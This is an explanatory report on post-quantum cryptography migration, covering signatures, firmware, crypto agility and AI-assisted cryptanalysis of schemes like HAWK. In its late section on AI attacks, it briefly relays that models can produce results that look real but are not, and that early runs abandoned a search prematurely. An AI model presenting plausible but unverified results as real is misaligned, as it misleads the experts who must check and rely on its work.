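The free certificate authority Let's Encrypt (2026) is building its own system, with more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency through the end of 2027. So a hospital will probably be able to get one of these certificates for its website for free in 2027.

The hospital can prepare by automating its certificate renewals. Staff might remember to renew a certificate by hand once a year, but the hospital shouldn't rely on them to remember every week. Google is also considering requiring authorities in its new program to issue certificates only through ACME, the standard protocol for automatic renewal.

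Certificates used inside an organization can move sooner because the same engineers control both ends of the connection. These certificates let staff laptops join the VPN, for example, or let one server authenticate another. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA for them, with 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap where ML-DSA is impossible. Google expected Chrome to support ordinary post-quantum certificates from private authorities by the end of 2026.

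The products may not be ready, though. According to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found in October that suppliers were shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged. That order made sense while forgery seemed to need a quantum computer. The December warning may speed suppliers up, but certificates depend on every product that issues, stores or checks them, and one product that can't handle ML-DSA can delay the rest. Buyers should ask each supplier now when it will support ML-DSA.

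### Firmware that nobody can change

Firmware is the hardest to migrate. When a device starts, a small program built into its chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next piece. Engineers call the built-in program and its public key the hardware root of trust. Manufacturers often make both permanent so that an attacker can't swap in another key, but then they can't replace them if the signature algorithm fails.

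The NSA tells operators to prioritize these signatures because they may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and warns that a bad purchase could require expensive hardware replacement. According to National Cryptologic Foundation slides on the agency's plans, the lead time can easily be a decade.

If engineers choose the signature scheme for an electricity meter's chip in 2026, the meter might go on sale in 2028 and stay on sale until 2032. A meter sold in 2032 might last 15 years, so the scheme would have to resist forgery until 2047.

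In a mailing-list discussion of a post-quantum slide deck, one participant proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for this problem. Another replied that forging an old session after ten years would be pointless, and that firmware was probably the only exception. He or she also doubted that anyone would install firmware with a forged 2025 signature on a computer in 2035. That doubt is reasonable for laptops, which people mostly replace within ten years, but much less convincing for meters, cars and hospital scanners, which their owners expect to last longer.

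If meters already in use have a permanent root, the electricity company could have them accept updates only over a connection that uses post-quantum certificates. This would stop a forger elsewhere on the network, but not one who has time to open the meter, so the company should first replace the meters that outsiders can reach most easily.

### Hash-based signatures and the danger of reuse

Manufacturers of new devices can avoid both elliptic curves and lattices by using hash-based signatures such as LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA. The security of these schemes depends on hash functions, which turn any file into a short value that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse.

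The basic idea of hash-based signatures needs little mathematics. To sign one bit, the signer chooses two secret random numbers and publishes their hashes. Revealing the first number signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash, but nobody can work out the other number from its hash.

Signing four bits takes four pairs of numbers, and the signer must use each pair only once. Suppose the signer signs 0101 and then uses the same pairs to sign 0110. The two messages begin with the same two bits, so one number in each of the first two pairs is still secret. But the signer has now revealed both numbers in each of the last two pairs. A forger can use them to sign 0100 or 0111, which the signer never approved.

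LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this method with the same weakness. They put thousands or millions of one-time keys into a hash tree, like the one for certificates, and the top hash becomes the public key. Cryptographers call these schemes stateful because the signer must track which one-time keys it has used.

If engineers back up a signing server after its 400th signature and the disk fails after the 500th, the restored server will reuse keys 401 to 500, which can break the scheme's security. The US standard therefore requires signing in special hardware that never lets the private key out. If that hardware breaks, nobody can restore the key. A cautious manufacturer would put two public keys, at only about 50 bytes each, in every device and keep the matching private keys in separate buildings.

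The keys can also run out. A manufacturer with ten models that releases four updates a year for each will need 800 signatures over 20 years, so a tree of 1,024 keys is enough. But if its developers sign a test version of every model each night with the same tree, they will use up the keys in 102 days.

SLH-DSA avoids this bookkeeping. It has so many internal keys that the signer can choose among them unpredictably, with a negligible chance of choosing the same one often enough to weaken security. Its signatures are larger and take longer to make. The sizes below are for LMS and XMSS trees of about a million keys, and for a version of SLH-DSA designed to be about as strong.

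| | LMS | XMSS | SLH-DSA-192s | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on | Hash functions | Hash functions | Hash functions | Structured lattices |
| Signature | 1,140 bytes | 1,732 bytes | 16,224 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Must track used keys | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CNSA 2.0 allows it for | Firmware and software | Firmware and software | Nothing | Any signature |

Signature size matters much less for firmware than for websites. If an update for the meter is 500,000 bytes, even the SLH-DSA signature adds about 3%, and the meter might receive only a few updates a year.

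The NSA recommends a version of LMS with shortened hashes. Stern (2026) presented the agency's list in March and expected no major revisions, so a supplier to US national security systems shouldn't count on the NSA adding SLH-DSA. The National Cryptologic Foundation slides suggest LMS or XMSS for devices with tightly controlled updates, and ML-DSA where many people sign large amounts of software.

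The November papers strengthen the case for hash-based signatures in permanent roots of trust. Anthropic's attack is far too slow to break ML-DSA today, but cryptographers will have 21 years to improve it during the life of a meter that has to last until 2047. If they succeeded, the owner of a web server could replace ML-DSA, but the owner of the meter couldn't. LMS makes sense for manufacturers that already run their signing hardware carefully. Others would be safer with SLH-DSA, which stays secure when a signing key is restored from a backup.

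### Signing with two schemes at once

A composite signature joins two signatures on the same message, and the verifier should accept it only if both are valid. A forger then has to break both schemes. Ed25519 adds only 64 bytes to a 2,420-byte ML-DSA-44 signature.

The argument for composites is much the same as for hybrid key exchange. The second scheme still protects users if ML-DSA or its software turns out to have a flaw. Some systems have already adopted composites. Ivezic reports that Apple's policy commits to them for S/MIME, a standard for signing and encrypting email. Valsorda tells administrators to move to OpenSSH keys of type ssh-mldsa44-ed25519. He thinks Ed25519 is probably weak, but a weak Ed25519 does no harm as long as the server checks both signatures.

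A composite signature usually brings less benefit than a hybrid key exchange. If someone breaks ML-KEM, the owner of recorded traffic can't do anything about the copies. After a break of ML-DSA, a website's owner can replace its certificate, and browsers can stop accepting the old kind. The second signature therefore protects the site only between the first forgery and that repair, though this could be a long time if the attacker keeps the break secret.

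Composites are also harder to introduce. Two computers can agree on a key exchange for one connection, but a certificate has to work for everyone who might check it. Certificate authorities, signing hardware and every program that checks the result must support each pairing of schemes. Once the classical half is useless, removing it will take another migration.

Mistakes are also harder to notice with signatures than with key exchange. If a browser leaves out half of a hybrid key exchange, it gets the wrong key and the connection fails. But a program that checks only half of a composite signature still accepts every genuine one, so nobody will notice the mistake until a forger exploits it.

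If 256-bit curves turn out to be weak, Ed25519 would add little to ML-DSA in a composite signature. The classical half could be P-384 or RSA-3072 instead, although Shor's algorithm would break those as well. For most websites and office networks, ML-DSA alone seems good enough if the owner can replace it quickly. Composites make more sense for signatures that will be checked for many years on equipment that is hard to update. A manufacturer could pair LMS with ML-DSA so that one careless reuse of an LMS key wouldn't be enough to forge a signature.

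### Retiring the old signature

None of these schemes helps while the device or browser still accepts the old one, because the forger can choose which signature to forge. Suppose the bank installs a Merkle tree certificate in 2027. An impostor who can forge classical signatures can still send the customer's browser a forged certificate of the old kind, and the browser accepts it because millions of other sites still use that kind.

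Chrome plans to deal with this in the third quarter of 2027 by letting sites opt in to downgrade protection, which makes the browser refuse their classical certificates. Until a site can opt in, its post-quantum certificate is useful preparation but doesn't stop a forger. Sites with many visitors on old browsers will have to keep a classical certificate for them, and those visitors will remain exposed.

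A device will accept forged updates for as long as it trusts the vulnerable algorithm, as Latacora warns. If its key is replaceable, the manufacturer could make the change in this order:

1. Send an update, signed with the old key, that adds the new key.
2. Check which devices have installed it.
3. Send another update, signed with the new key, that removes the old key and blocks a return to earlier firmware.
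4. Keep the first update available for devices that were in a warehouse or switched off.

The first two steps give no protection against forgery without the third. Manufacturers may be tempted to skip the third step because everything already works and removing a key could disable a device by mistake.

The first step also has an unknown deadline. The device uses the old key to check the update that installs the new one. Once an attacker can forge a signature that passes this check, the device can't tell the manufacturer's update from a malicious one, and someone may have to visit every meter in person.

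## Building systems whose algorithms can be replaced

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guidance on the subject, also known as CSWP 39, defines cryptographic agility as the "capabilities needed to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms" while "preserving security and ongoing operations". For example, an electricity company has this agility if it can replace a meter's algorithms from its office. Keeping everything running is the hard part, since changing an algorithm is much easier when the system can be shut down.

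Past replacements took far longer than planned because so many other systems still needed the old algorithms. NIST standardized AES in 2001 to replace an older cipher, Triple DES, but didn't disallow Triple DES until 2024. In 2005 researchers found that SHA-1, a hash function common in signatures, was weaker than expected. NIST told federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, but its current deadline for moving away from SHA-1 completely is the end of 2030.

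Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writes that cryptography "is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". This is true of the better protocols but less true of the products that use them, because most early designers expected their algorithms to last as long as the product, as Barker and colleagues point out.

### What engineers need to build in

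Suppose the hospital group's archive encrypts each scan with a separate AES key and protects that key with ML-KEM-1024. The choices the archive's designers make now will mostly determine how easily engineers can replace ML-KEM in ten years.

The simplest way to make an algorithm replaceable is to label every stored file with which algorithm and key it uses. If files that begin with 01 use ML-KEM and files that begin with 02 use its successor, the software can read both during the change. Without labels, engineers may have to convert the whole archive at once. When GitHub (2022) moved database columns to a new encryption standard, most of the effort went into reading and upgrading the old formats and changing keys.

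Protocols also need labels for their algorithms. A protocol can give each algorithm its own code, or use one code for a whole set, called a cipher suite. Four key exchanges, three signature schemes and three ciphers need ten separate codes, or 36 suite codes to cover every combination. Suites make it easier to rule out bad combinations, but the list grows quickly. A protocol with neither kind of code has to identify its algorithms by its version number, so a standards body has to write a new version to change even one algorithm.

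Applications should also get their cryptography from one shared library or service. IBM Research's *It’s time for cryptography to get its own abstraction layer* says that today's libraries still "bake the algorithm choice into the calling code". A more flexible program would call a function for protecting archive files, and the library would choose the algorithm. Large companies don't always share cryptographic code. According to *Cryptographic Agility*, a developer's blog post that relays a 2020 conference panel, Microsoft found 50 separate implementations of the hash function MD5 in the Windows code.

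A library can't hide every difference between schemes. Two computers that already have each other's elliptic-curve public keys can compute a shared secret without sending anything more. With ML-KEM, one computer has to send the other a ciphertext, so engineers have to redesign any protocol that relies on computing the secret without a further message.

The choice of algorithm belongs in a configuration file that administrators can edit without changing the program. Barker and colleagues describe a policy that blocks new encryption with Triple DES but still allows decryption, so that people can open old files. The same exception is dangerous for signatures, because a program that still accepts an old signature scheme will also accept new forgeries.

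A system that fixes the size of its key and signature fields may not have room for those of a replacement algorithm. A database column with 64 bytes for an Ed25519 signature can't hold the 2,420 bytes of an ML-DSA-44 signature. A programmer who now allows exactly 1,184 bytes for an ML-KEM-768 key is repeating the mistake, because an HQC-3 key takes 4,514 bytes.

Devices also need signed updates, and the signature scheme should be the most conservative algorithm in the device. Engineers can repair any other algorithm with an update, but only as long as nobody can forge updates.

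Old systems often have none of these parts, and the people who wrote them may have left. For such systems, Barker and colleagues suggest a gateway, a separate machine that applies modern encryption to the traffic passing through it. The second tunnel around the hospital group's old VPN works this way. It protects traffic only between the gateways, so traffic inside either building's network still has only the old encryption.

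### Old files and old signatures

If a million scans take up 100 megabytes each, re-encrypting all of them means rewriting 100 terabytes. The archive could instead use its old private key to recover each scan's AES key, then protect that key with the new scheme. It would then rewrite only the protected keys, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes with ML-KEM-1024.

The shortcut leaves each scan encrypted with its old AES key. If a spy copied the protected keys before the change and can break ML-KEM, they can recover the AES keys and read any scans they steal later. An archive that worries about this should re-encrypt the scans with new AES keys. Either way, it also has to deal with its backups, which still contain the old versions.

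Suppose two companies sign a contract with P-256 in 2026, and forging P-256 signatures becomes practical in 2032. After that, a court can't tell the real contract from a forgery with a false date. An archive can prevent this if, before 2032, it adds its own dated signature, made with a stronger scheme, that covers both the contract and the original signatures. The companies don't have to take part. A signature added later would prove only that the document existed at a time when forgery was already possible.

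Different people often control a system's connections and the files it sends. *Planning a Post-Quantum Migration for Enterprise Java* (Eisele, 2026) follows a record from an employee benefits website to an insurer, which receives it in a nightly batch. The gateway team can change the encryption between the browser and the website, but it doesn't control the format of the file sent to the insurer. A manager who hears that "the benefits system has migrated" should ask whether the connection or the file format has changed.

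### One replacement from start to finish

Suppose that on 1 March 2031 NIST announces that agencies must stop using ML-KEM by the end of the year, because someone has found a better attack that runs on ordinary computers. HQC is ready to replace it. The hospital group uses a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 for a million connections a day between its systems and its partners' systems. The group decides to meet NIST's deadline. The results in the table are invented.

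| Start | What engineers do | What they measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Search the inventory for ML-KEM and compare it with connection logs | Share of ML-KEM connections that come from listed systems | 96%, with eight systems missing from the list |
| 15 March | Add a hybrid with HQC to every system, but still prefer the old one | Share of systems that accept the new hybrid | 70% after one month, 95% after three |
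| 1 July | Prefer the new hybrid for 1% of connections, then 10%, then all | Share of connections moved, failures and added delay | 99.5% moved by September |
| 1 October | Refuse the old hybrid for an hour, then a day, then permanently | Failed connections, and which devices made them | 50 infusion pumps can't connect |
| 1 November | Change the protection on stored files and destroy the old private keys | Share of files converted | 100% by 1 December |

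The whole replacement takes nine months. The new hybrid has to be available nearly everywhere before it becomes the preferred option, because a connection can use it only if both computers support it. If it works on the computers that start 90% of connections and on the servers that receive 80%, between 70% and 80% of connections can use it. Staff who look only at the first figure won't see why the share of connections using the hybrid has stopped rising.

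The 99.5% figure still leaves 5,000 connections a day that have not moved. These might come from thousands of devices that each failed once, or from 50 infusion pumps that connect 100 times each. Engineers should count devices as well as connections, because those pumps could matter more to a patient than everything that has already moved.

Barker and colleagues warn that knowledge of the new algorithm's security and actual use "will always be imperfect", so nobody can be completely sure that removing the old one is safe. The group therefore refuses the old hybrid for only an hour at first. If the pumps fail, engineers can turn the hybrid back on, then update the pumps or put them behind a gateway.

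The steps for replacing a signature scheme must follow a stricter order, because every program that checks signatures has to accept the new scheme before anyone relies on it alone. The email standard S/MIME dealt with a similar problem in encryption by adding AES in 2004 but not requiring it until 2010.

### Why the web can change faster than the phone network

Chrome is already replacing P-256. Google announced the change in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), 102 days before the 15 March deadline.

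Hurst gives three reasons why the web can meet such a date:

- Browser makers decide which authorities to trust, so one company can set a deadline and enforce it.
- Most certificates last 90 days, and software renews them automatically.
- Every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA, so visitors don't have to change anything.

A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on 3 March, before the deadline. A 200-day certificate, the longest now allowed, would last until 21 June, so its owner has to replace it early.

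US caller ID has regulators who could set a date, but it lacks the other two advantages. It uses P-256 in three places: the signature on each call, the phone companies' certificates, and the signature on the list of trusted authorities. A September 2025 revision allowed P-384 keys in the certificates, but the phone companies still have to update the software that signs and checks calls, and the authorities' P-256 root certificates all last until 2035 or later.

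### Making the change routine

Hurst, who was responsible for cryptography in Windows in the early 2000s, thinks organizations should treat changing algorithms as ordinary maintenance. He advises them to "build migration mechanisms and exercise them in production" and to use the current migration to fix the design decisions that made change hard. Based on his experience with such projects, he expects that by the time everyone agrees an attack is practical, organizations will wish they had started years earlier.

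Web certificates are good evidence for this. Few website owners could replace a certificate by hand within 15 weeks without forgetting something, but automatic renewal will do it for most of them. The argument is weaker for caller ID, because a company still has to wait for all the others, however often it practises.

Hurst's *Crypto agility isn’t a checkbox* recommends "crypto drills", in which staff respond to a pretend deprecation or compromise. The hospital group could announce that ML-KEM has failed, pick ten systems at random, and time how long engineers take to move them to another algorithm and back. If each system takes two days of work, 240 systems will take 480 days, or about six months for four engineers. The selection has to be random because the systems that staff volunteer will usually be the easiest.

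A drill can also find programs with fixed-size buffers, servers that don't apply the central policy, and suppliers whose emergency numbers no longer work. But it finds only the faults that the test can trigger. Switching to a test version of HQC would reveal a buffer that is too small for it, but switching from X25519 to P-384 won't, because a P-384 public key is only 97 bytes.

INFORMS (2026) calls agility a "demonstrable ability", which is a useful standard for judging suppliers. Barker and colleagues suggest four levels of maturity, from unplanned work in separate teams to continuous monitoring reported to executives. These levels can help a large organization find gaps in its management, but a buyer would learn more from watching the supplier change an algorithm on a working device.

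### How an attacker can exploit the choice

When two computers can choose among several algorithms, an attacker between them may be able to make them choose a weak one, which is called a downgrade attack. The best-known examples in TLS go back to US export rules of the 1990s, which limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad. TLS therefore included deliberately weak "export" options with 512-bit keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept supporting these options.

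In 2015 David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described an attack called Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. An attacker on the network could make a browser and a server use a 512-bit key exchange even though both supported a much stronger one. After a week of advance computation, the researchers could break an individual exchange in about a minute. They could compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular HTTPS websites.

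TLS checked for tampering only at the end of the opening exchange, when both computers confirmed that they had seen the same messages. The confirmation used a key that came from the exchange itself, so an attacker who had already broken the weak exchange could forge the confirmation. The server's signature was strong enough to prevent this, but it didn't cover the choice of option.

Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys. TLS 1.3 dropped the export options, and its servers sign the whole opening exchange, including the list of algorithms the browser offered. Barker and colleagues give the general rule that a negotiation should be protected at least as strongly as the strongest option the two computers might choose.

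Websites don't fully meet that standard yet. A server may offer ML-KEM, but a classical signature still protects the choice of key exchange. An attacker who could forge that signature during a connection could remove ML-KEM from the list of methods the browser offers, or simply impersonate the server. Neither attack works on traffic recorded earlier, because the attacker has to interfere during the connection.

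### Options that nobody uses

Logjam exploited options that software still supported even though almost nobody needed them. Barker and colleagues advise removing algorithms once a standards body disallows them, and periodically reviewing which of the others people still use. Each extra option adds code to test, and programmers are less likely to notice a bug in code that rarely runs.

A system can also lose its ability to change if nobody uses it. TLS has always had a version number so that browsers and servers could move to newer versions. But by the time engineers designed TLS 1.3, many servers and firewalls had only ever handled a few version numbers and rejected connections with a new one. The designers had to leave the old number in place and put the real one elsewhere in the message. Chrome now adds meaningless codes, chosen at random from a reserved set, to its lists of options. Servers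 should ignore these codes, and any that don't will fail soon enough for somebody to fix them.

At Microsoft, Hurst worked on a feature that let countries add their own national ciphers to Windows by installing a single file. Each new cipher needed extensive testing and could prevent Windows from communicating with other systems. Some countries installed their ciphers under the names of existing standard ones, so the algorithm labels were wrong. Hurst now considers swapping arbitrary algorithms into a live system "fundamentally impractical".

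An organization that removes every unused scheme has nothing to switch to, but a reserve it never uses may not work when needed. It could send a small share of real traffic, perhaps 1%, through a hybrid that includes the reserve scheme. That would keep the software tested without making anyone rely on the reserve scheme alone. For most organizations, one scheme in daily use and one in reserve should be enough.

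### One fixed suite

Some designers avoid negotiation. Jason Donenfeld's VPN protocol WireGuard, which he described in a 2017 paper, uses one fixed set of algorithms: Curve25519 for key exchange, ChaCha20-Poly1305 for encryption and BLAKE2s for hashing. Administrators can't choose a weak option, and attackers have no negotiation to tamper with. The original version had fewer than 4,000 lines of code, which one person can read. But if any of the algorithms fails, everyone has to install a new version.

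This month's warning affects the 2017 design because it relies on Curve25519, one of the 256-bit curves now under suspicion. Someone who runs a web server can change a setting to prefer a hybrid, but the 2017 design has no such setting. Its first message is also only 148 bytes, too small to hold an ML-KEM-768 public key.

The design allows each pair of computers to add a secret 256-bit key that they already share. An eavesdropper who later breaks the curve would still need that key to read the traffic. This works well for a company with three offices, where an administrator can install the keys in an afternoon, but a company with 10,000 staff phones has to create, deliver and protect 10,000 keys.

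With a fixed suite, a server may still have to support two versions of the protocol during a change, and the administrator has to stop updated computers from using the old one. But there are only two combinations to test, compared with 36 in the earlier example.

The fixed suite is better when one owner controls both ends and can update them within days, as with a company's VPN or a messaging app that forces updates. When thousands of independent owners have to change at their own pace, as on the web, negotiation is better. Public websites would have had a hard time adopting ML-KEM if every browser and server had needed to switch on the same day.

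TLS 1.3 is a sensible compromise. Earlier versions had accumulated more than 300 cipher suites, but TLS 1.3 launched with five, and it negotiates key exchange and signatures separately. Valsorda's October recommendations to programmers take a similar approach, mostly naming one or two choices for each job. His summary recommends only ML-DSA-44 for signatures. A programmer who follows his list gets much of the simplicity of a fixed suite and can still use protocols that let the algorithms be changed later.

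### What agility can't repair

Agility can't protect data that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Suppose an organization starts using ML-KEM alone in 2027 and someone publishes a practical attack in 2031. If the organization takes nine months to replace ML-KEM, an eavesdropper will have collected four years and nine months of readable traffic. If it takes five years, the eavesdropper will have nine years' worth. Replacing ML-KEM quickly helps a lot, but only a second scheme in a hybrid could have protected the traffic from the first four years.

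Agility doesn't help against an attack that somebody keeps secret, because it helps only after the organization learns that it needs to change. With signatures, a fast replacement can prevent nearly all the harm if it comes before the first forgery. An organization that can do only some of this work should therefore prioritize hybrids for key exchange and fast replacement for signatures.

Agility also can't change hardware that accepts no updates. Engineers can reprogram some chips after installation, and a phone company can replace a removable SIM card, but in most cryptographic chips the algorithms are part of the circuit. For these, Barker and colleagues recommend choosing the most conservative version of each algorithm at the start, based on how long the device has to last. If that choice proves wrong, the owner has to replace the chip, which may mean replacing the whole device if the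 chip is soldered in place.

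## Whether attacking cryptography makes it stronger

A manufacturer that solders a chip into a meter meant to last 15 years has to guess which algorithm will stay secure that long. Nobody has proved that ML-KEM or any of its rivals is secure, so the main evidence for an algorithm is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. AI could greatly improve that evidence by searching for attacks more thoroughly than people ever have. It could also find attacks faster than anyone can replace the broken schemes.

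### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed results like Anthropic's lattice attack in a Fortune commentary on 4 December, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She thinks confidence in a scheme should come from serious attempts to break it that failed, not from an absence of attacks. She sees AI as a new tool for making those attempts and for designing stronger schemes.

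Goldwasser accepts that researchers may have to delay publishing a discovery that threatens systems in use, to give others time to assess it and prepare repairs, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that open inquiry and hostile review made modern cryptography strong, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. Slowing honest researchers wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

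She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Fortune discloses this at the top of the article. Most practical homomorphic encryption relies on structured lattices, so she has a commercial reason to want readers to stay calm about Anthropic's attack. This doesn't explain why she wants the research to continue, since more attacks on lattices could hurt her company's products.

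### The HAWK result

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, is a good test of her argument because AI weakened it before anyone depended on it. According to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), it had 555-byte signatures and needed no floating-point arithmetic, so many people saw it as a successor to FN-DSA. In December 2025, NIST encouraged cryptographers to keep attacking HAWK and its rivals, in a reminder Liu sent to the agency's public mailing list. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

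Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published a much faster way to recover a HAWK private key. The table gives the estimated number of operations.

| Version | Before | After | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | A practice target for attackers |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | Ordinary use |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | Highest security |

The work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the practice version, fell by a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key took three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If the time scales with the number of operations, the same server would previously have needed about 28,000 years. The versions meant for real use were still far too hard to break, but breaking HAWK-512 would no longer take close to the 2^143 operations that NIST estimates for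 AES-128.

The work was cheap by the field's standards. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave project management advice. HAWK had already passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer and CIRG member, noted that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics (Green 2026, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*). The model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. This should worry designers more than an attack that needed new mathematics would, because many other schemes may have weaknesses that experts could have found but didn't have time to look for.

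The result was easy to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and posted the attack to NIST's mailing list on 28 July. A cryptographer independently confirmed it within about five hours, according to a timeline reconstructed from the list by Qtonic Quantum (2026), which sells cryptographic inventories. The same timeline shows that the designers, who had already had weeks to consider the attack, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post.

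Larger keys could have restored HAWK's strength, but small size was most of its appeal. The largest version's public key and signature together already took up about as much space as ML-DSA-44's. Without that advantage, there was little reason to finish standardizing HAWK.

Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor, a company that manages digital certificates, told CyberScoop that research like this proves NIST's process is working (*Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*). She is right that HAWK, the weak scheme, left the process before anyone had to replace it. But NIST had just promoted HAWK after evaluating it. Anthropic had no duty to examine the scheme and happened to spend $100,000 doing so. The process would have looked much worse if Anthropic had waited until after standardization.

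There were hints before the 2026 attack on HAWK. NIST had called HAWK's security assumptions "relatively novel", as John Mattsson noted in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). In 2024 researchers broke the first version of one assumption, and HAWK's team amended it. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) gave reasons to trust the amended version. They concluded that their work did not affect HAWK's security, though it opened a new avenue that "may be theoretically interesting". The 2026 attack came from the same general direction. Their conclusion was accurate when they wrote it, but an engineer could easily have read it as a guarantee.

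### SIKE and Rainbow

Researchers broke two post-quantum schemes in 2022 without help from AI. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with an attack that ran in about an hour. Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a key for the smallest proposed version of Rainbow, one of NIST's three signature finalists, in a weekend on a laptop.

| Scheme | Basic design published | Stage when it fell | Years in public |
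|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2005 | Finalist | 17 |
| SIKE | 2011 | Fourth-round candidate | 11 |
| HAWK | 2022 | Third-round candidate for extra signatures | 4 |

The news report *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* noted that SIKE was broken only a month after NIST moved it to the fourth round. Cryptographers on NIST's mailing list immediately discussed a change that might save it. One of them warned in the thread *Key recovery attack on SIDH* that "attacks always get better, never worse", so nobody could yet be confident in the change. Within weeks, other researchers extended the attack to the changed version.

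All three schemes failed while they were still candidates, which supports Goldwasser in one respect. The cases also suggest that "years of public review" is a poor measure of safety. Rainbow's 17 years of review didn't mean 17 years of hard work on attacking it. Green argues that too few people have studied even RSA, which is far older, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, and that fewer still have studied newer code-based and lattice schemes.

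A break can still be useful to designers. Rainbow was an elaborate version of an older, simpler signature scheme called UOV, and Beullens's attack did much less damage to UOV than to Rainbow. Four of the nine candidates that NIST advanced in May (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA) belong to the same family. Designers had learned which of Rainbow's additions to avoid, which only an attack could have shown them.

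Green thinks AI has become good at cryptanalysis at the best possible time, because the world is already choosing new algorithms. An attack on a candidate in 2026 disappoints its designers, but the same attack in 2036 could force everyone to migrate again. The exception, he adds, is that AI might undermine all the hard problems at once, leaving nothing to migrate to.

### When a failed attack counts as evidence

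If cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, it matters a lot how hard the attackers tried. Anthropic's other result from July, on a weakened version of AES, is an example. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often practise on versions with fewer. Claude's first runs gave up, and one concluded that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find".

A researcher then told the model to look for original ideas and to stop changing the target. After three more days it found the main idea for a seven-round attack that was eventually 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The full cipher is unaffected, and even the seven-round attack can't be carried out in practice. But if Anthropic had stopped after the first runs and reported that its best model couldn't improve on the known attacks, the report would have been true but very misleading.

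CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 test problems, gives a rough idea of how often models miss weaknesses. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes its main results. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that people already knew how to break in practice, so even the best model missed about one in seven. They presumably do worse on weaknesses that nobody has written about.

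If a new scheme starts with a 10% chance of containing a serious weakness, the right-hand column gives the chance that remains after a search finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would find a weakness if there were one | Chance of a weakness after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 86% | 1.5% |
| 65% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A failed search for attacks removes most of the doubt if it was thorough, but almost none if it was cursory. If a lab reports its effort, as CIRG asked, readers can roughly estimate how much doubt the search removes. They can't do that if the lab only announces that it "found no attack". CIRG itself counted Anthropic's failed search for attacks on unstructured lattices as evidence without giving a figure for the effort behind it.

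Labs have little reason to publish failed attacks. A new attack makes headlines, while a paper reporting that HQC survived a $2 million search would interest a few hundred people. It would be very useful to them, though, because some have to decide whether to put HQC in a chip. A public record of failed attacks could also help keep people from overestimating how fragile cryptography is when a lab tries 50 schemes and breaks one.

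Without a public record of the attacks labs have tried, outsiders can see only that no lab has announced an attack on a given scheme. Labs may have tried and failed, or never tried. Since this autumn there is also a real possibility that a lab succeeded and told only the government, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence of a scheme's security than it was in July.

More attacks also mean more claims to check. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green finds that models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. On NIST's list, cryptographers responding to the HAWK attack asked that AI-generated claims come with machine-checkable proofs or working attacks on small versions. That is a reasonable minimum, because plausible but mistaken claims could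 otherwise take up the time experts need to assess real attacks.

### Finding a flaw before users can replace the scheme

HAWK had no users, so nobody had to do anything when it failed. But a flaw in something deployed, such as P-256, can be used to attack real systems, and finding it makes those systems safer only once their owners have replaced the algorithm. Until then, Goldwasser's argument depends on the defenders having a head start.

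Estimates of that head start are short. A source quoted by Reuters said some people put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones (Geo News 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). The investor Nic Carter expects discoveries to follow in Chinese open-weight models after six to nine months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Carter but guesses closer to 12 months (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*). These figures don't measure how long a rival would need to find a particular attack. That could take much longer, or less time if someone steals the work.

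These estimates can still be compared with the hospital group's invented migration times. With a 90-day head start, the group could barely finish the second tunnel around its patient records, which takes three months. With a year, it could also move the merger file. Replacing the card terminals takes three years, so on any of these estimates an attacker could have the method well before finance finished.

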